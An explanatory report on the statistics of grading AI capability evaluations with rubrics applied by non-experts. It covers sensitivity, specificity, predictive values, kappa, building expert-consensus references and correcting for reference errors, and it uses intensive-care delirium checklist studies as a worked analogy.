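# Sensitivity and specificity of capability evaluations scored with rubrics by non-expert graders

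## Rubrics, graders and the two kinds of grading error

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers run these evaluations on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly to find out whether a model could help a person cause serious harm, for example by talking a novice through dangerous laboratory work. If the test is multiple-choice, a few lines of code can grade it. Experimental plans, long explanations of why a procedure failed, and logs of a model's attempts at multi-step tasks are harder to grade. Someone has to read them, because they can be good in many ways and go wrong in even more.

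To keep that reading consistent, evaluators use a rubric: a written list of criteria, with scoring rules, against which a grader judges an answer, plan or performance. A criterion is one item on the list, and the grader usually marks it as met or not met. Here is an invented example. A model has answered the question of how to calibrate a pH meter before measuring the acidity of rainwater, and a chemist has listed six steps that a good answer includes:

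1. rinse the electrode with distilled water between solutions;
2. begin with a pH 7 buffer (a solution of known acidity);
3. use a second buffer, such that the sample's pH falls between the two;
4. pour fresh buffer for each calibration and throw it away afterwards;
5. wait for the reading to settle before confirming it;
6. read one buffer again at the end as a check.

Each step earns a point. The cut-off is five points, so an answer with five or six counts as positive, meaning that the model has shown it can explain the technique. An answer with four or fewer counts as negative.

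Real rubrics look much like this. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a collection of 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, and two of those questions have six yes-or-no criteria each. Other evaluations use far longer lists. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) describes 750 life-science research tasks with 19,020 criteria in total, about 25 per task. Its criteria also carry different weights. In one published example, on choosing cancer therapies, each criterion is worth from 1 to 10 points.

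Small scoring rules can decide whether an answer passes. Rao and Callison-Burch let the grader reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and the evaluator then chooses how to count that reply. Suppose an answer meets four criteria, fails one, and has one that the grader could not assess. With a pass mark of 70%, the answer passes if the evaluator drops the unclear criterion (four out of five, or 80%) but fails if the evaluator counts it as zero (four out of six, or 67%).

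### Who writes the rubric and who applies it

Specialists write rubrics because most of the expertise needed for grading goes into choosing the criteria. A chemist knows that calibrating a pH meter with only one buffer can leave it badly wrong at other acidities, and that the brand of buffer hardly matters. The 173 people who wrote the tasks for *LifeSciBench* all had doctorates and at least two years of work in biotechnology or pharmaceuticals.

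Once a rubric exists, a cheaper grader can perhaps apply it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) supports this division of labour with an experiment on exams. Given a rubric, small language models awarded the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of grader accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less. The result may not carry over to plans for experiments, because the rubric relied almost entirely on the exams' official answers, and such plans seldom have one. Graders who agree with each other may also be making the same mistake.

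In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had language models write stepwise instructions for common laboratory procedures. They built an automated grader for these instructions because evaluations that rely on human specialists are often slow and costly.

The non-experts who grade in place of specialists include contractors, research assistants and crowdworkers recruited online. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recruited three administrative assistants to grade school essays and three research assistants to grade 48 answers about biology techniques. The research assistants, who had taken at most introductory college biology, needed about four hours and used the same rubric as the doctoral-level biologists whose grades served as the standard.

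Dev and colleagues roughly estimated that an autograder, a language model that applies a rubric, was more than a thousand times cheaper than these people. A "non-expert grader" is any language model, or any person without specialist training in the subject, that applies a rubric written by specialists. A model may know more biology than a research assistant, but whether it grades as a biologist would has to be measured separately.

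### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Evaluators assess graders against an expert-consensus reference, which is the judgement of several specialists, combined by a stated rule and treated as correct. A true case is an item in which the capability is present according to that reference. True cases make up the positive class, and a grader marks an answer positive when they judge that the capability is present. Evaluators estimate how often graders err from the calibration set, which consists of the items that both the graders and the experts have scored.

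Suppose a model produces 2,000 answers, of which 100 are true cases. The prevalence, the share of true cases among all answers, is then 5%. A non-expert grader correctly flags 47 of the 100 true cases and wrongly flags 38 of the other 1,900 answers.

| | True case | Not a true case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader marks positive | 47 hits | 38 false alarms | 85 |
| Grader marks negative | 53 misses | 1,862 correct rejections | 1,915 |
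| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Six common measures come out of these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of true cases that the grader marks positive | 47 / 100 | 47% |
| Specificity | share of other items that the grader marks negative | 1,862 / 1,900 | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | share of positive grades that are correct | 47 / 85 | 55% |
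| Negative predictive value | share of negative grades that are correct | 1,862 / 1,915 | 97% |
| Accuracy | share of all grades that are correct | 1,909 / 2,000 | 95.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | (0.9545 − 0.9118) / (1 − 0.9118) | 0.48 |

Papers on AI often use other names for two of these: "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for the positive predictive value.

Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table of counts. Adding another thousand answers without the capability would leave the sensitivity where it is. The predictive values run along the rows and mix the two columns, so they move with prevalence. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula for the positive one:

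positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If half the answers were true cases, the same grader would have a positive predictive value of 96% and a negative predictive value of 65%. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, but add that a study's design and population can shift both.

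*Measuring agreement among several raters* describes Cohen's kappa as the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is removed from consideration. The grader and the reference agree on 95.45% of the answers. The grader marks 4.25% of answers positive, and the reference labels are 5% positive. Labels assigned at random in those proportions would both be positive 0.2% of the time and both negative 91.0% of the time, so chance agreement is about 91.2%. The observed agreement exceeds this by 4.3 percentage points out of a possible 8.8, which gives a kappa of 0.48. The formula for two-by-two tables in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* gives the same figure directly from the four counts.

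### Which class is positive

Readers can interpret sensitivity and specificity only if they know what "positive" stands for, and authors differ. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use it for a correct answer, as this report does. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), on language models that check the quality of written requirements, uses it for the presence of a fault. Both choices are legitimate. Darghan, Ruiz-Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance*, call the choice arbitrary and dependent on context.

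The choice does change the figures, however. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that swapping the labels swaps sensitivity and specificity, and turns precision into the negative predictive value. Suppose an evaluator keeps every grade in the running example but uses "positive" to mean that the answer is harmless. The grader now has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 47%. Its precision rises from 55% to 97%, and its F1 score, a popular summary that combines precision with recall, rises from 0.51 to 0.98.

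Someone who reads "sensitivity 98%" in a safety report and assumes the usual medical meaning will conclude that the grader catches almost every dangerous answer, when it misses more than half. The reader can't detect this mistake from accuracy or kappa, because both are the same whichever class is called positive. Every report of sensitivity or specificity should therefore state, next to the number, which class is positive.

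### Errors on a criterion, an answer and a model

A grader can be wrong about a single criterion, about whether an answer reaches the cut-off, or, through many such errors, about what the model can do. The error rate for one of these judgments can't simply be converted into the error rate for another.

Rao and Callison-Burch report results for single criteria. A language model without worked examples agreed with the human graders of the chemistry answers on 639 of 819 decisions, or 78%. How many whole answers such a grader would misjudge depends on how its errors are distributed across answers. In the pH meter example, suppose a grader recognises each criterion that the answer meets 90% of the time, never gives credit for one that it fails, and errs independently each time. An answer that contains all six steps will reach the cut-off of five about 89% of the time. An answer that contains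 exactly five will reach it only if the grader recognises every one, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A low error rate per criterion can therefore produce a high one per answer, especially when many of the answers that should pass only just meet the cut-off.

The assumption that grading errors are independent across criteria is also questionable. A grader who does not know what a buffer is may misgrade four of the six criteria for that reason. On other answers, a grader can wrongly give one point and wrongly withhold another, so that the errors cancel and the verdict is correct by luck.

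Models are usually judged by the share of their answers that pass. In *LifeSciBench*, an answer passes if it earns 70% of the available points, and the headline result is the share of tasks a model passes. The strongest model passed 36.1% of tasks but earned 57.6% of the points on average, so even with perfect grading, how capable it appears depends on which figure one reads.

Grading errors distort the share of answers graded positive. Lee and colleagues show that the expected share of positive grades equals the sensitivity times the true share, plus the false-alarm rate times the remainder. In the running example, this gives 4.25%, close to the true 5%, because the 53 misses and 38 false alarms nearly offset each other. They would not for a more capable model. If 40% of the answers showed the capability, the same grader would report 20%. For a predecessor with a true share of 20%, the grader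 would report 11%, so a 20-point increase between the two generations would look like 9 points. Grading more answers would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the distortion.

### What a miss costs and what a false alarm costs

A company may run an evaluation to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability and can be released without extra safeguards. Each miss removes some evidence of danger. Enough misses give the company a false all-clear, and it may not discover the mistake until after release. False alarms cause needless delay and restrict people with legitimate questions. After a few of them, staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

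False alarms also take less work to correct than misses. In the running example, an expert could find all 38 false alarms by rereading the 85 answers graded positive. Finding the 53 misses would mean rereading the other 1,915 answers, and evaluators brought in non-experts to avoid that work.

Doctors have long faced this choice, and Monaghan and colleagues advise anyone who sets a cut-off to weigh the consequences of both errors for that particular test. Their example is a measure used to screen 2,162 men for prostate cancer. At the original investigators' preferred cut-off, 1,400 men without significant cancer would have gone for a biopsy, and the test would have missed only 10 of the 499 men who had it. A higher cut-off would have raised specificity from 16% to 57% but lowered sensitivity from 98% to 72%.

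The analogy with urology probably understates the case for tolerating false alarms in grading, because taking some of a specialist's time for a needless rereading does less harm than putting a patient through a needless biopsy.

That holds only if someone does the rereading. With a specificity of 98%, a model that never shows the capability will get about 40 positive grades in 2,000 answers. A model that shows it in 1% of its answers will get about 49, and chance could easily produce that difference. Unchecked false alarms can therefore hide a rare capability almost as well as misses do.

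Which error matters more also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If a company wants to sell its model as a planner of chemistry experiments, false alarms make the model look more capable than it is, so a buyer should ask about specificity first.

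## Building an expert-consensus reference

A mistake in the reference distorts the measured sensitivity and specificity of every grader. To build a reference, an evaluator has several specialists grade the same items independently, measures how far they agree, settles their disagreements by a rule chosen in advance, and records the items that stay unsettled. Medical researchers follow the same steps when no single test can confirm a disease, and they call the result a panel diagnosis. The accuracy figures for the delirium checklists in the next section are based on panels of this kind.

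Published studies often describe their expert-panel procedures vaguely. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies and found that 67 (83%) omitted information needed to replicate the study. Only 29 explained how the panel handled disagreements. The term "consensus diagnosis" was often ambiguous, because it could mean a particular way of reaching agreement or simply that a panel existed. *The LEADING guideline* now provides reporting standards for such panels, which evaluators of AI could also use.

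### Choosing specialists and keeping them blind

The specialists should know the task itself. For the pH meter rubric, a technician who calibrates meters every week may be better than a professor of theoretical chemistry. If the items draw on several fields, so should the panel. Bertens and colleagues advise having the same members judge every item, or at least keeping one member or one field of expertise constant. They also suggest an odd number of members if the panel will vote. Three quarters of the panels whose size they could determine had only two or three members, which they thought low given that researchers use panels for difficult diagnoses.

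A panel that votes needs at least three experts, because two who disagree produce a tie. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, reduces the work by having two annotators judge each item independently and an expert decide only where they differ. The expert reviewed 65 flagged decisions, and the final comparison covered 700. If both annotators make the same mistake, though, probably nobody will look at the item again.

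Each specialist should grade without seeing anyone else's grades. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians classified each patient without knowing their colleagues' votes, which protected them from group pressure. They also did not know the result of the blood test being evaluated. If they had, they might have leaned towards it and made the test look more accurate than it was, a problem diagnostic researchers call incorporation bias.

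Blinding a medical panel to the test result withholds information that might have helped it reach the right diagnosis. Two of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed therefore had the panel decide twice, first without the result and then with it. Evaluators of AI answers have less reason to add the second decision, because a non-expert grader has read the same answer as the experts, so the grade adds no new facts about it.

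*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) shows how a reference can lose its independence. One clinician graded each criterion, reconsidered the grade only if at least two of three autograders disagreed with it, and made the final decision. This check can only move the reference towards the autograders, and it misses any mistakes they share with the clinician. The autograders matched the clinician on 93% to 95% of 552 grades, but any grades the clinician had changed on reconsideration would have raised those figures.

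### How far experts disagree

The evaluator should measure agreement on the experts' independent grades, before anyone discusses them. The evaluator can expect disagreement like that in HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one model's response to one conversation with one criterion that the response either meets or fails. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 94.1% had only two graders.

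A 22.5% disagreement rate is high given that the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people assigning grades at random in that proportion would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so kappa is a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas then examined what the grades depended on. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance, and the physician who applied it for 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case. Some of that remainder reflects real differences between responses that met a criterion and responses that did not, rather than disagreement, because their model has no separate term for the response.

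The small share for physicians means that few of them were consistently strict or lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information had a larger effect on whether graders agreed. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain (odds ratio 2.55). They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was ambiguous, almost the same as with no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01).

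Evaluators can therefore put the relevant facts into the task. If a question about calibration does not mention that the meter accepts only one buffer, one chemist may fail an answer that another, equally knowledgeable chemist passes. But better questions will not remove most of the disagreement, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so there is no way to tell how much from these data. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis in 53% of biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding. An evaluator can measure this with little extra work by giving graders some of the same items again, unannounced, a few weeks later.

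*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) can be used to compare junior with senior experts. Two groups of Chinese physicians graded the same responses from 11 models to 250 clinical cases. Each case had 30 criteria, which gave 82,500 decisions per group. In the first group, 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, who are still in specialist training. In the second, 39 of the 45 were attending physicians, and the other six were more senior.

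The two groups marked similar shares of the criteria as met, 51.0% for the first and 54.3% for the second, but they often disagreed about which ones. Zheng and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Random grading would score about 0.5 when the two labels are equally common. The groups' macro-F1 averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the responses. Because the labels were almost evenly balanced, this mean implies that the groups made opposite decisions on somewhat more than a fifth of the criteria.

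Many of the disputes concerned how explicit an answer had to be. For example, a patient with long-standing diabetes reported chest tightness and near-fainting. One model's response identified the danger but gave only general advice where the criteria required specifics, such as when to seek emergency care. The groups disagreed on whether general advice was enough. Macro-F1 was 0.25 for that response and 0.92 for another model's response to the same patient. Rubric writers could settle many of these disputes in advance by stating whether an implied step counts.

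Neither group of physicians is obviously the right reference, and the choice changes any grader's score. GPT-5.1, used as an autograder, had a macro-F1 of 0.779 against the mainly resident group and 0.738 against the mainly attending group.

Experts outside medicine disagree about as often. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, judged 4,052 items and disagreed on 23% of them. Three people have more chances to disagree than two, so the analysts probably agreed somewhat more than the HealthBench physicians did. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, reports a kappa of 0.59 between pairs of experts across 101 tasks.

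Agreement among experts also depends on the type of criterion. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians graded 108 responses about a cancer of the upper throat. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 84% of ratings on average. Agreement was 69% for criteria about whether a response had correctly judged the patient's current state and the sufficiency of the evidence, compared with 78% for other criteria on the same four-level scale. Evaluations of experimental plans contain many judgments of this kind, such as whether a plan includes enough controls.

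### Voting, averaging, discussion and Delphi rounds

A majority vote is quick and anyone can check it. It also finds more true cases than a single expert, as long as the experts miss different cases. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured this gain on 1,813 photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists independently graded each photograph for diabetic damage, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

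Each specialist had a specificity of about 99% against that consensus but a sensitivity of only 74% to 82%, with moderate or worse disease counted as positive. Their majority vote had a sensitivity of 88%, missing 25 of 210 cases, and the majority had called 22 of those 25 eyes free of the disease. Among the other 1,603 photographs, the vote produced 10 false alarms. Specialists, too, can miss many cases while raising very few false alarms, and a majority vote recovers only some of the missed cases.

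These figures can't prove that discussion gets closer to the truth than voting, because Krause and colleagues used the outcome of the discussion as the truth. The reasons for the disagreements are more persuasive. A specialist reviewed the cases in which a separate panel of ophthalmologists had voted differently from the consensus, and found that the most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In a discussion, one person can point out such a detail, or an overlooked error in step 14 of a laboratory protocol, and the others can look again. The retina specialists also used the discussions to agree on more exact boundaries between the grades.

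Discussion takes a lot of specialists' time, and the most senior or most confident member may sway the others. Bertens and colleagues note that members can influence one another for better or worse, and that nobody has established whether group decisions are better than combined individual ones. Of the studies they reviewed, 51 used a group decision and 17 combined individual assessments.

Delphi rounds let experts exchange some of their reasoning with less pressure to conform. The experts grade privately, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the grades and the reasons for them. The experts then grade again, usually for a set number of rounds or until enough of them agree. A junior expert can contradict a senior one without either knowing it. The process is slow, though, and experts may move their grades towards the middle just to finish.

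Agreement is a poor sign of success in any of these procedures. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an editor model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five language-model autograders disagreed most. On a set of text summaries, the autograders then agreed more with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, rose by 0.069), but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. Human experts may respond differently, since they can give each other reasons. Still, an evaluator should ask what changed the experts' minds before treating a rise in agreement as an improvement.

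Averaging experts' scores is a better way to set a reference score than a pass/fail verdict. If three chemists give the same answer about a pH meter 3, 5 and 6 points, and the pass mark is 5, the average of 4.7 fails the answer even though two of the three would have passed it. The average shows that the answer is borderline, which a majority vote does not, but it also lets one unusually harsh expert decide the verdict.

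Evaluators who combine expert grades by majority vote must also specify whether the experts vote on each criterion or on the final verdict, because the two methods can give opposite results. Suppose three chemists each award an answer four of the six points, which is below the pass mark, and each withholds points for a different pair of criteria. A vote on the verdict fails the answer unanimously. But two of the three chemists marked each criterion as met, so a vote on each criterion gives the answer all six points and it passes comfortably.

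For most capability evaluations, a sensible compromise is to have three specialists grade every item independently, accept the grades they all agree on, and discuss the rest. This still misses any true case that all three overlooked, so the panel should also discuss a small random sample of the unanimous items.

### Items the experts cannot settle

Some items will remain in dispute, so the panel needs a label for them. In *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children*, a patient counted as "indeterminate" if the experts reached no majority or if most of them chose that label. One panel reviewed by Bertens and colleagues instead counted the disease as absent whenever its members disagreed. In a safety evaluation, that rule would count disputed evidence of a dangerous capability as evidence that the capability is absent.

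Dropping the unsettled items usually makes the graders look more accurate than they are, because experts tend to split over borderline answers, which non-experts probably also find hardest. It is safer to calculate the results several times, under different assumptions about those items. In the running example, the grader found 47 of 100 true cases. Suppose the experts had been unable to settle 20 further items, 5 of which the grader marked as positive. If all 20 are true cases, sensitivity falls to 52 out of 120, or 43%. If none are, it stays at 47%. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the result depends on the unsettled items.

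### When the reference is wrong

Even a careful panel makes mistakes, and a few errors in the reference can make a good grader seem inaccurate. If 100 of 1,000 answers are true cases (a prevalence of 10%), an expert reference with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% will mark 90 of those cases as positive, along with 45 of the other 900 answers.

Now suppose a grader makes no mistakes. Of the 135 answers labeled positive in the reference, the grader marks 90 as positive, for an apparent sensitivity of 67%. Of the 865 labeled negative, the grader marks 855 as negative, for an apparent specificity of 99%. All 45 apparent misses are answers that the experts wrongly labeled positive, but they make the grader look cautious and seem to miss a third of the true cases.

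The size of the effect depends on prevalence and the experts' specificity. The table shows how a perfect grader would appear to perform if the reference's sensitivity were fixed at 90%.

| Prevalence | Specificity of the reference | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 27% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 95% | 67% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 98.9% |
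| 50% | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |

When true cases are rare, most of the drop in apparent sensitivity comes from the experts' false alarms. Their misses lower apparent specificity, but only slightly, because there are so many negatives. As prevalence rises, the bias shifts from sensitivity to specificity, a pattern that *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* also describes. An evaluator who expects few true cases should therefore have the experts use their extra time to recheck their positive grades.

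The same reasoning covers graders who do make mistakes. Let *P* be the prevalence, *S* and *C* the sensitivity and specificity of the reference, and *s* and *c* those of the grader:

apparent sensitivity = (*P* × *S* × *s* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *C*) × (1 − *c*)) / (*P* × *S* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *C*))

The grader in the running example had a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 98%, at a prevalence of 5%. If those are the true values, the grader's apparent sensitivity against this imperfect reference would be 24%.

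*Multinomial tree models for assessing the status of the reference* points out that errors in the reference also bias the estimate of prevalence. In the example with 1,000 answers, the reference counts 135 positives when there are 100, so a model would appear to show the capability 35% more often than it does.

All of this assumes that the grader and the experts err independently. If they make the same mistakes, the comparison can overestimate the grader's accuracy. For example, if a rubric omits an essential step, both experts and non-experts may pass answers that lack it. In the extreme case, a grader who copied the reference exactly would appear perfect, although their true sensitivity would be 90% and their specificity 95%.

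Errors shared with the reference can also distort a comparison between two graders. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with those of the reference and the other's were not. This could easily happen when comparing an autograder trained on the panel's grades with research assistants who have never seen them, and it would favor the autograder.

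### Finding out whose error it is

The most direct check is to send the disputed items to specialists who have not graded them. In the example, the perfect grader and the reference disagree on 55 answers, and a good second panel would agree with the grader on nearly all of them. If the grader were wrong, the panel would mostly agree with the reference.

The second panel must not know who gave which grade. It should also receive a random sample of items on which the grader and the reference agreed, mixed in with the disputed ones. Rechecking only the disagreements would bias the result in the grader's favour, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. Even a panel that decided by coin toss would side with the grader on about half of the disputed answers. The sample of agreed items shows how often the grader and the reference were both wrong, and the evaluator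 can scale that rate up to the whole set.

An evaluator who has a good estimate of the reference's error rates can correct for them instead. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* deals with corrections of this kind. If errors are independent, the formula for sensitivity is:

true sensitivity = (share positive for both − (1 − *C*) × share positive for the grader) / (share positive for the reference − (1 − *C*))

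In the example, this gives (0.090 − 0.05 × 0.100) / (0.135 − 0.05) = 1, which is the correct sensitivity for a perfect grader. *C* is hard to find. One source is a set of answers into which a specialist has deliberately inserted mistakes, so that the right grade is not in dispute. When true cases are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can also change the result substantially. If the evaluator had assumed that the experts' specificity was 97% instead of 95%, the formula would have given a sensitivity of 83%.

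Latent-class models treat the true status of each item as unknown. They estimate the prevalence and each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreements, without taking any grader as the reference. Two graders are too few, because their yes-or-no grades produce four combinations, which supply only three independent figures, while the model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each grader). Three graders produce eight combinations, which supply seven independent figures for seven unknowns. That is just enough to solve the model, but only by assuming that all three graders err independently, and no data are left to test that assumption.

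Allowing for shared errors adds more unknowns than the data can support. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* faces this problem in an example where one test is used twice and the reference is a record of cancer diagnoses. To get an answer, the review assumes that the test has the same error rates both times, that its errors are independent of those in the records, and that the records contain no false positives. The last assumption is reasonable for cancer records but much harder to defend for a panel judging whether a laboratory plan would work.

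Three specialists from the same laboratory are likely to make the same mistakes, and a latent-class model that assumes their errors are independent will tend to count those shared mistakes as correct. Choosing specialists with different training makes the assumption more plausible. If the budget allows only one check, a blind second panel is a better choice than the model, because its members can explain their verdicts and the evaluator can check the explanations against the answer.

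## Clinical checklists with high specificity and low sensitivity

Hospitals have long used something close to rubric grading, and in a few places specialists have rechecked every verdict, including the negative ones. One of the clearest cases concerns delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness that tends to come and go during the day. Nurses look for it with a short checklist, the Confusion Assessment Method for the Intensive Care Unit (CAM-ICU), which has four criteria:

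1. the patient's mental state has changed suddenly, or it fluctuates;
2. the patient cannot pay attention, which the nurse tests with pictures or a series of letters;
3. the patient's level of consciousness is abnormal;
4. the patient's thinking is disorganised, which the nurse tests with a few questions and a command, such as to hold up a certain number of fingers.

A patient counts as delirious if the first two criteria and at least one of the others are present. The assessment takes a few minutes and requires no psychiatric training.

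### Ten intensive care units

*Delirium assessment in daily critical care with the CAM-ICU* (Van Eijk, Van den Boogaard and Slooter, 2011) measured how well the checklist works in ordinary use. Teams of three delirium experts, from psychiatry, geriatrics and neurology, visited ten intensive care units twice. They tested each patient's cognition, read the medical file and applied the standard psychiatric definition of delirium. The units' nurses had assessed the same patients with the CAM-ICU, and neither group knew the other's conclusions.

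The experts saw 282 patients and excluded 101 who were comatose. They diagnosed delirium in 75 of the remaining 181. The nurses had found 35 of those 75. The published percentages are enough to rebuild the whole table:

| | Delirious (experts) | Not delirious (experts) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse marks positive | 35 | 2 | 37 |
| Nurse marks negative | 40 | 104 | 144 |
| Total | 75 | 106 | 181 |

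The nurses' assessments had a sensitivity of 47% (95% confidence interval 35% to 58%) and a specificity of 98% (93% to 100%). Nurses and experts agreed on 139 of the 181 patients (77%), with a kappa of 0.48. A hospital relying on the nurses' assessments would have reported delirium in 20% of these patients, whereas the experts found it in 41%.

A positive result was almost always right (35 of 37), but a negative result was much less informative, because 40 of the 144 patients who had one were delirious. The journal version of the study, *Routine use of the confusion assessment method for the intensive care unit* (van Eijk, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2011), reports these results as likelihood ratios, the factors by which a result changes the odds of delirium. A positive result multiplied the odds by 24.7, while a negative result only halved them.

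The figure of 24.7 is imprecise because it depends on two false alarms. A third would have lowered it to 16.5, and the confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 100. The low sensitivity is based on 40 misses and is much harder to attribute to chance.

Differences in timing alone are unlikely to explain the nurses' misses. Delirium fluctuates, so a nurse and an expert team who saw a patient at different hours might both have been right, but then about as many patients should have been judged delirious only by the nurses as only by the experts. The experts alone identified 40 cases, and the nurses alone identified 2. The medical files may explain part of this imbalance, because the experts could have learned from them about episodes at other times of day. Mistakes by the experts can't explain much of it. With delirium this common, a perfect grader would still appear to find about 93% of cases when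 compared with a panel that had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

### The same checklist in other hands

Other studies of the CAM-ICU found much higher sensitivities. *The Confusion Assessment Method for the ICU (CAM-ICU)*, a guide from the geriatric nursing institute HIGN, covers studies in which research nurses applied the CAM-ICU. *Delirium in the ICU* (Cavallazzi, Saad and Marik, 2012) reviews an early single-centre study of bedside nurses and several later ones.

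Two further studies compared different graders on much the same patients. In *The 2014 updated version of the Confusion Assessment Method*, Chanques, Ely and colleagues (2018) had researchers apply the checklist to 108 patients in a French unit and asked the patients' own nurses and doctors for their impression without a checklist. Neuropsychological experts provided the reference. In *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version of the confusion assessment method*, a nurse and an intensive care doctor both used the checklist, and a psychiatrist provided the reference.

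| Who applied the CAM-ICU | Source | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research nurses | HIGN | 93–100% | 89–100% |
| Bedside nurses, single centre | Cavallazzi and colleagues | 93–100% | 98–100% |
| Various assessors, later studies | Cavallazzi and colleagues | 64–81% | 88–98% |
| Researchers | Chanques and colleagues | 83% | 100% |
| Nurse, Arabic version | *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version of the confusion assessment method* | 74% | 98% |
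| Intensivist, Arabic version | *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version of the confusion assessment method* | 56% | 92% |
| Bedside nurses, routine care | Van Eijk and colleagues | 47% | 98% |

Specificity varies by only about ten points across these graders, while sensitivity varies by more than fifty. Specificity alone is therefore a poor guide to which graders missed half the cases.

Meta-analyses report a sensitivity for the checklist well above the 47% found in the ten-unit study. *The confusion assessment method for the intensive care unit (CAM-ICU)* reports a pooled sensitivity of 80.0% and a specificity of 95.9%. Serpa Neto, Nassar Júnior and colleagues (2012), in *Delirium screening in critically ill patients*, report 76.0% and 95.7%. But Cavallazzi and colleagues point out that the ten-unit study was the only one in two such reviews that took place outside a research setting.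 The pooled figures therefore mostly describe how well the checklist can work when researchers run it, and a hospital that quotes them for its own nurses is assuming an accuracy it should measure. An evaluator who takes a figure for a grader's accuracy from a paper on rubric design makes the same assumption.

Cavallazzi and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the assessors' training and experience, and partly to the mix of patients. An abstract by Kongpolprom in the conference volume *ESICM LIVES 2016* (Sivakumar, Taccone and colleagues, 2016) gives fairly direct evidence that nurses often don't know how to use the checklist. It describes a written test of 69 nurses in two Bangkok units that had used the CAM-ICU for four months. The nurses judged five case descriptions and could consult the checklist. About 60% did not know how to interpret the criterion on mental state, especially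 the part about fluctuation. Only 29% correctly detected hypoactive delirium, in which the patient is quiet and slow instead of agitated, and 80% were confused about how to judge partly sedated patients.

A written test can't measure sensitivity at the bedside, but it removes the pressure of a busy shift, and these nurses still made the kind of errors that would lead to missed cases. A patient can't count as delirious unless the nurse marks the mental-state criterion as met, so misreading that one criterion is enough to miss the case. Nurses find quiet, hypoactive patients the hardest to identify, and these cases are not mild. According to Cavallazzi and colleagues, hypoactive and mixed delirium are the most common types in intensive care, and in one group of surgical patients, 32% of those with the hypoactive type died within six months, compared with 8.7% of those with other types.

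Experience with the checklist does not necessarily solve this problem. *Delirium in the intensive care unit* reports interviews with 32 nurses at a hospital that had used the CAM-ICU for more than ten years. Their difficulties included gaps in their knowledge of its steps, a lack of training and patients who would not cooperate.

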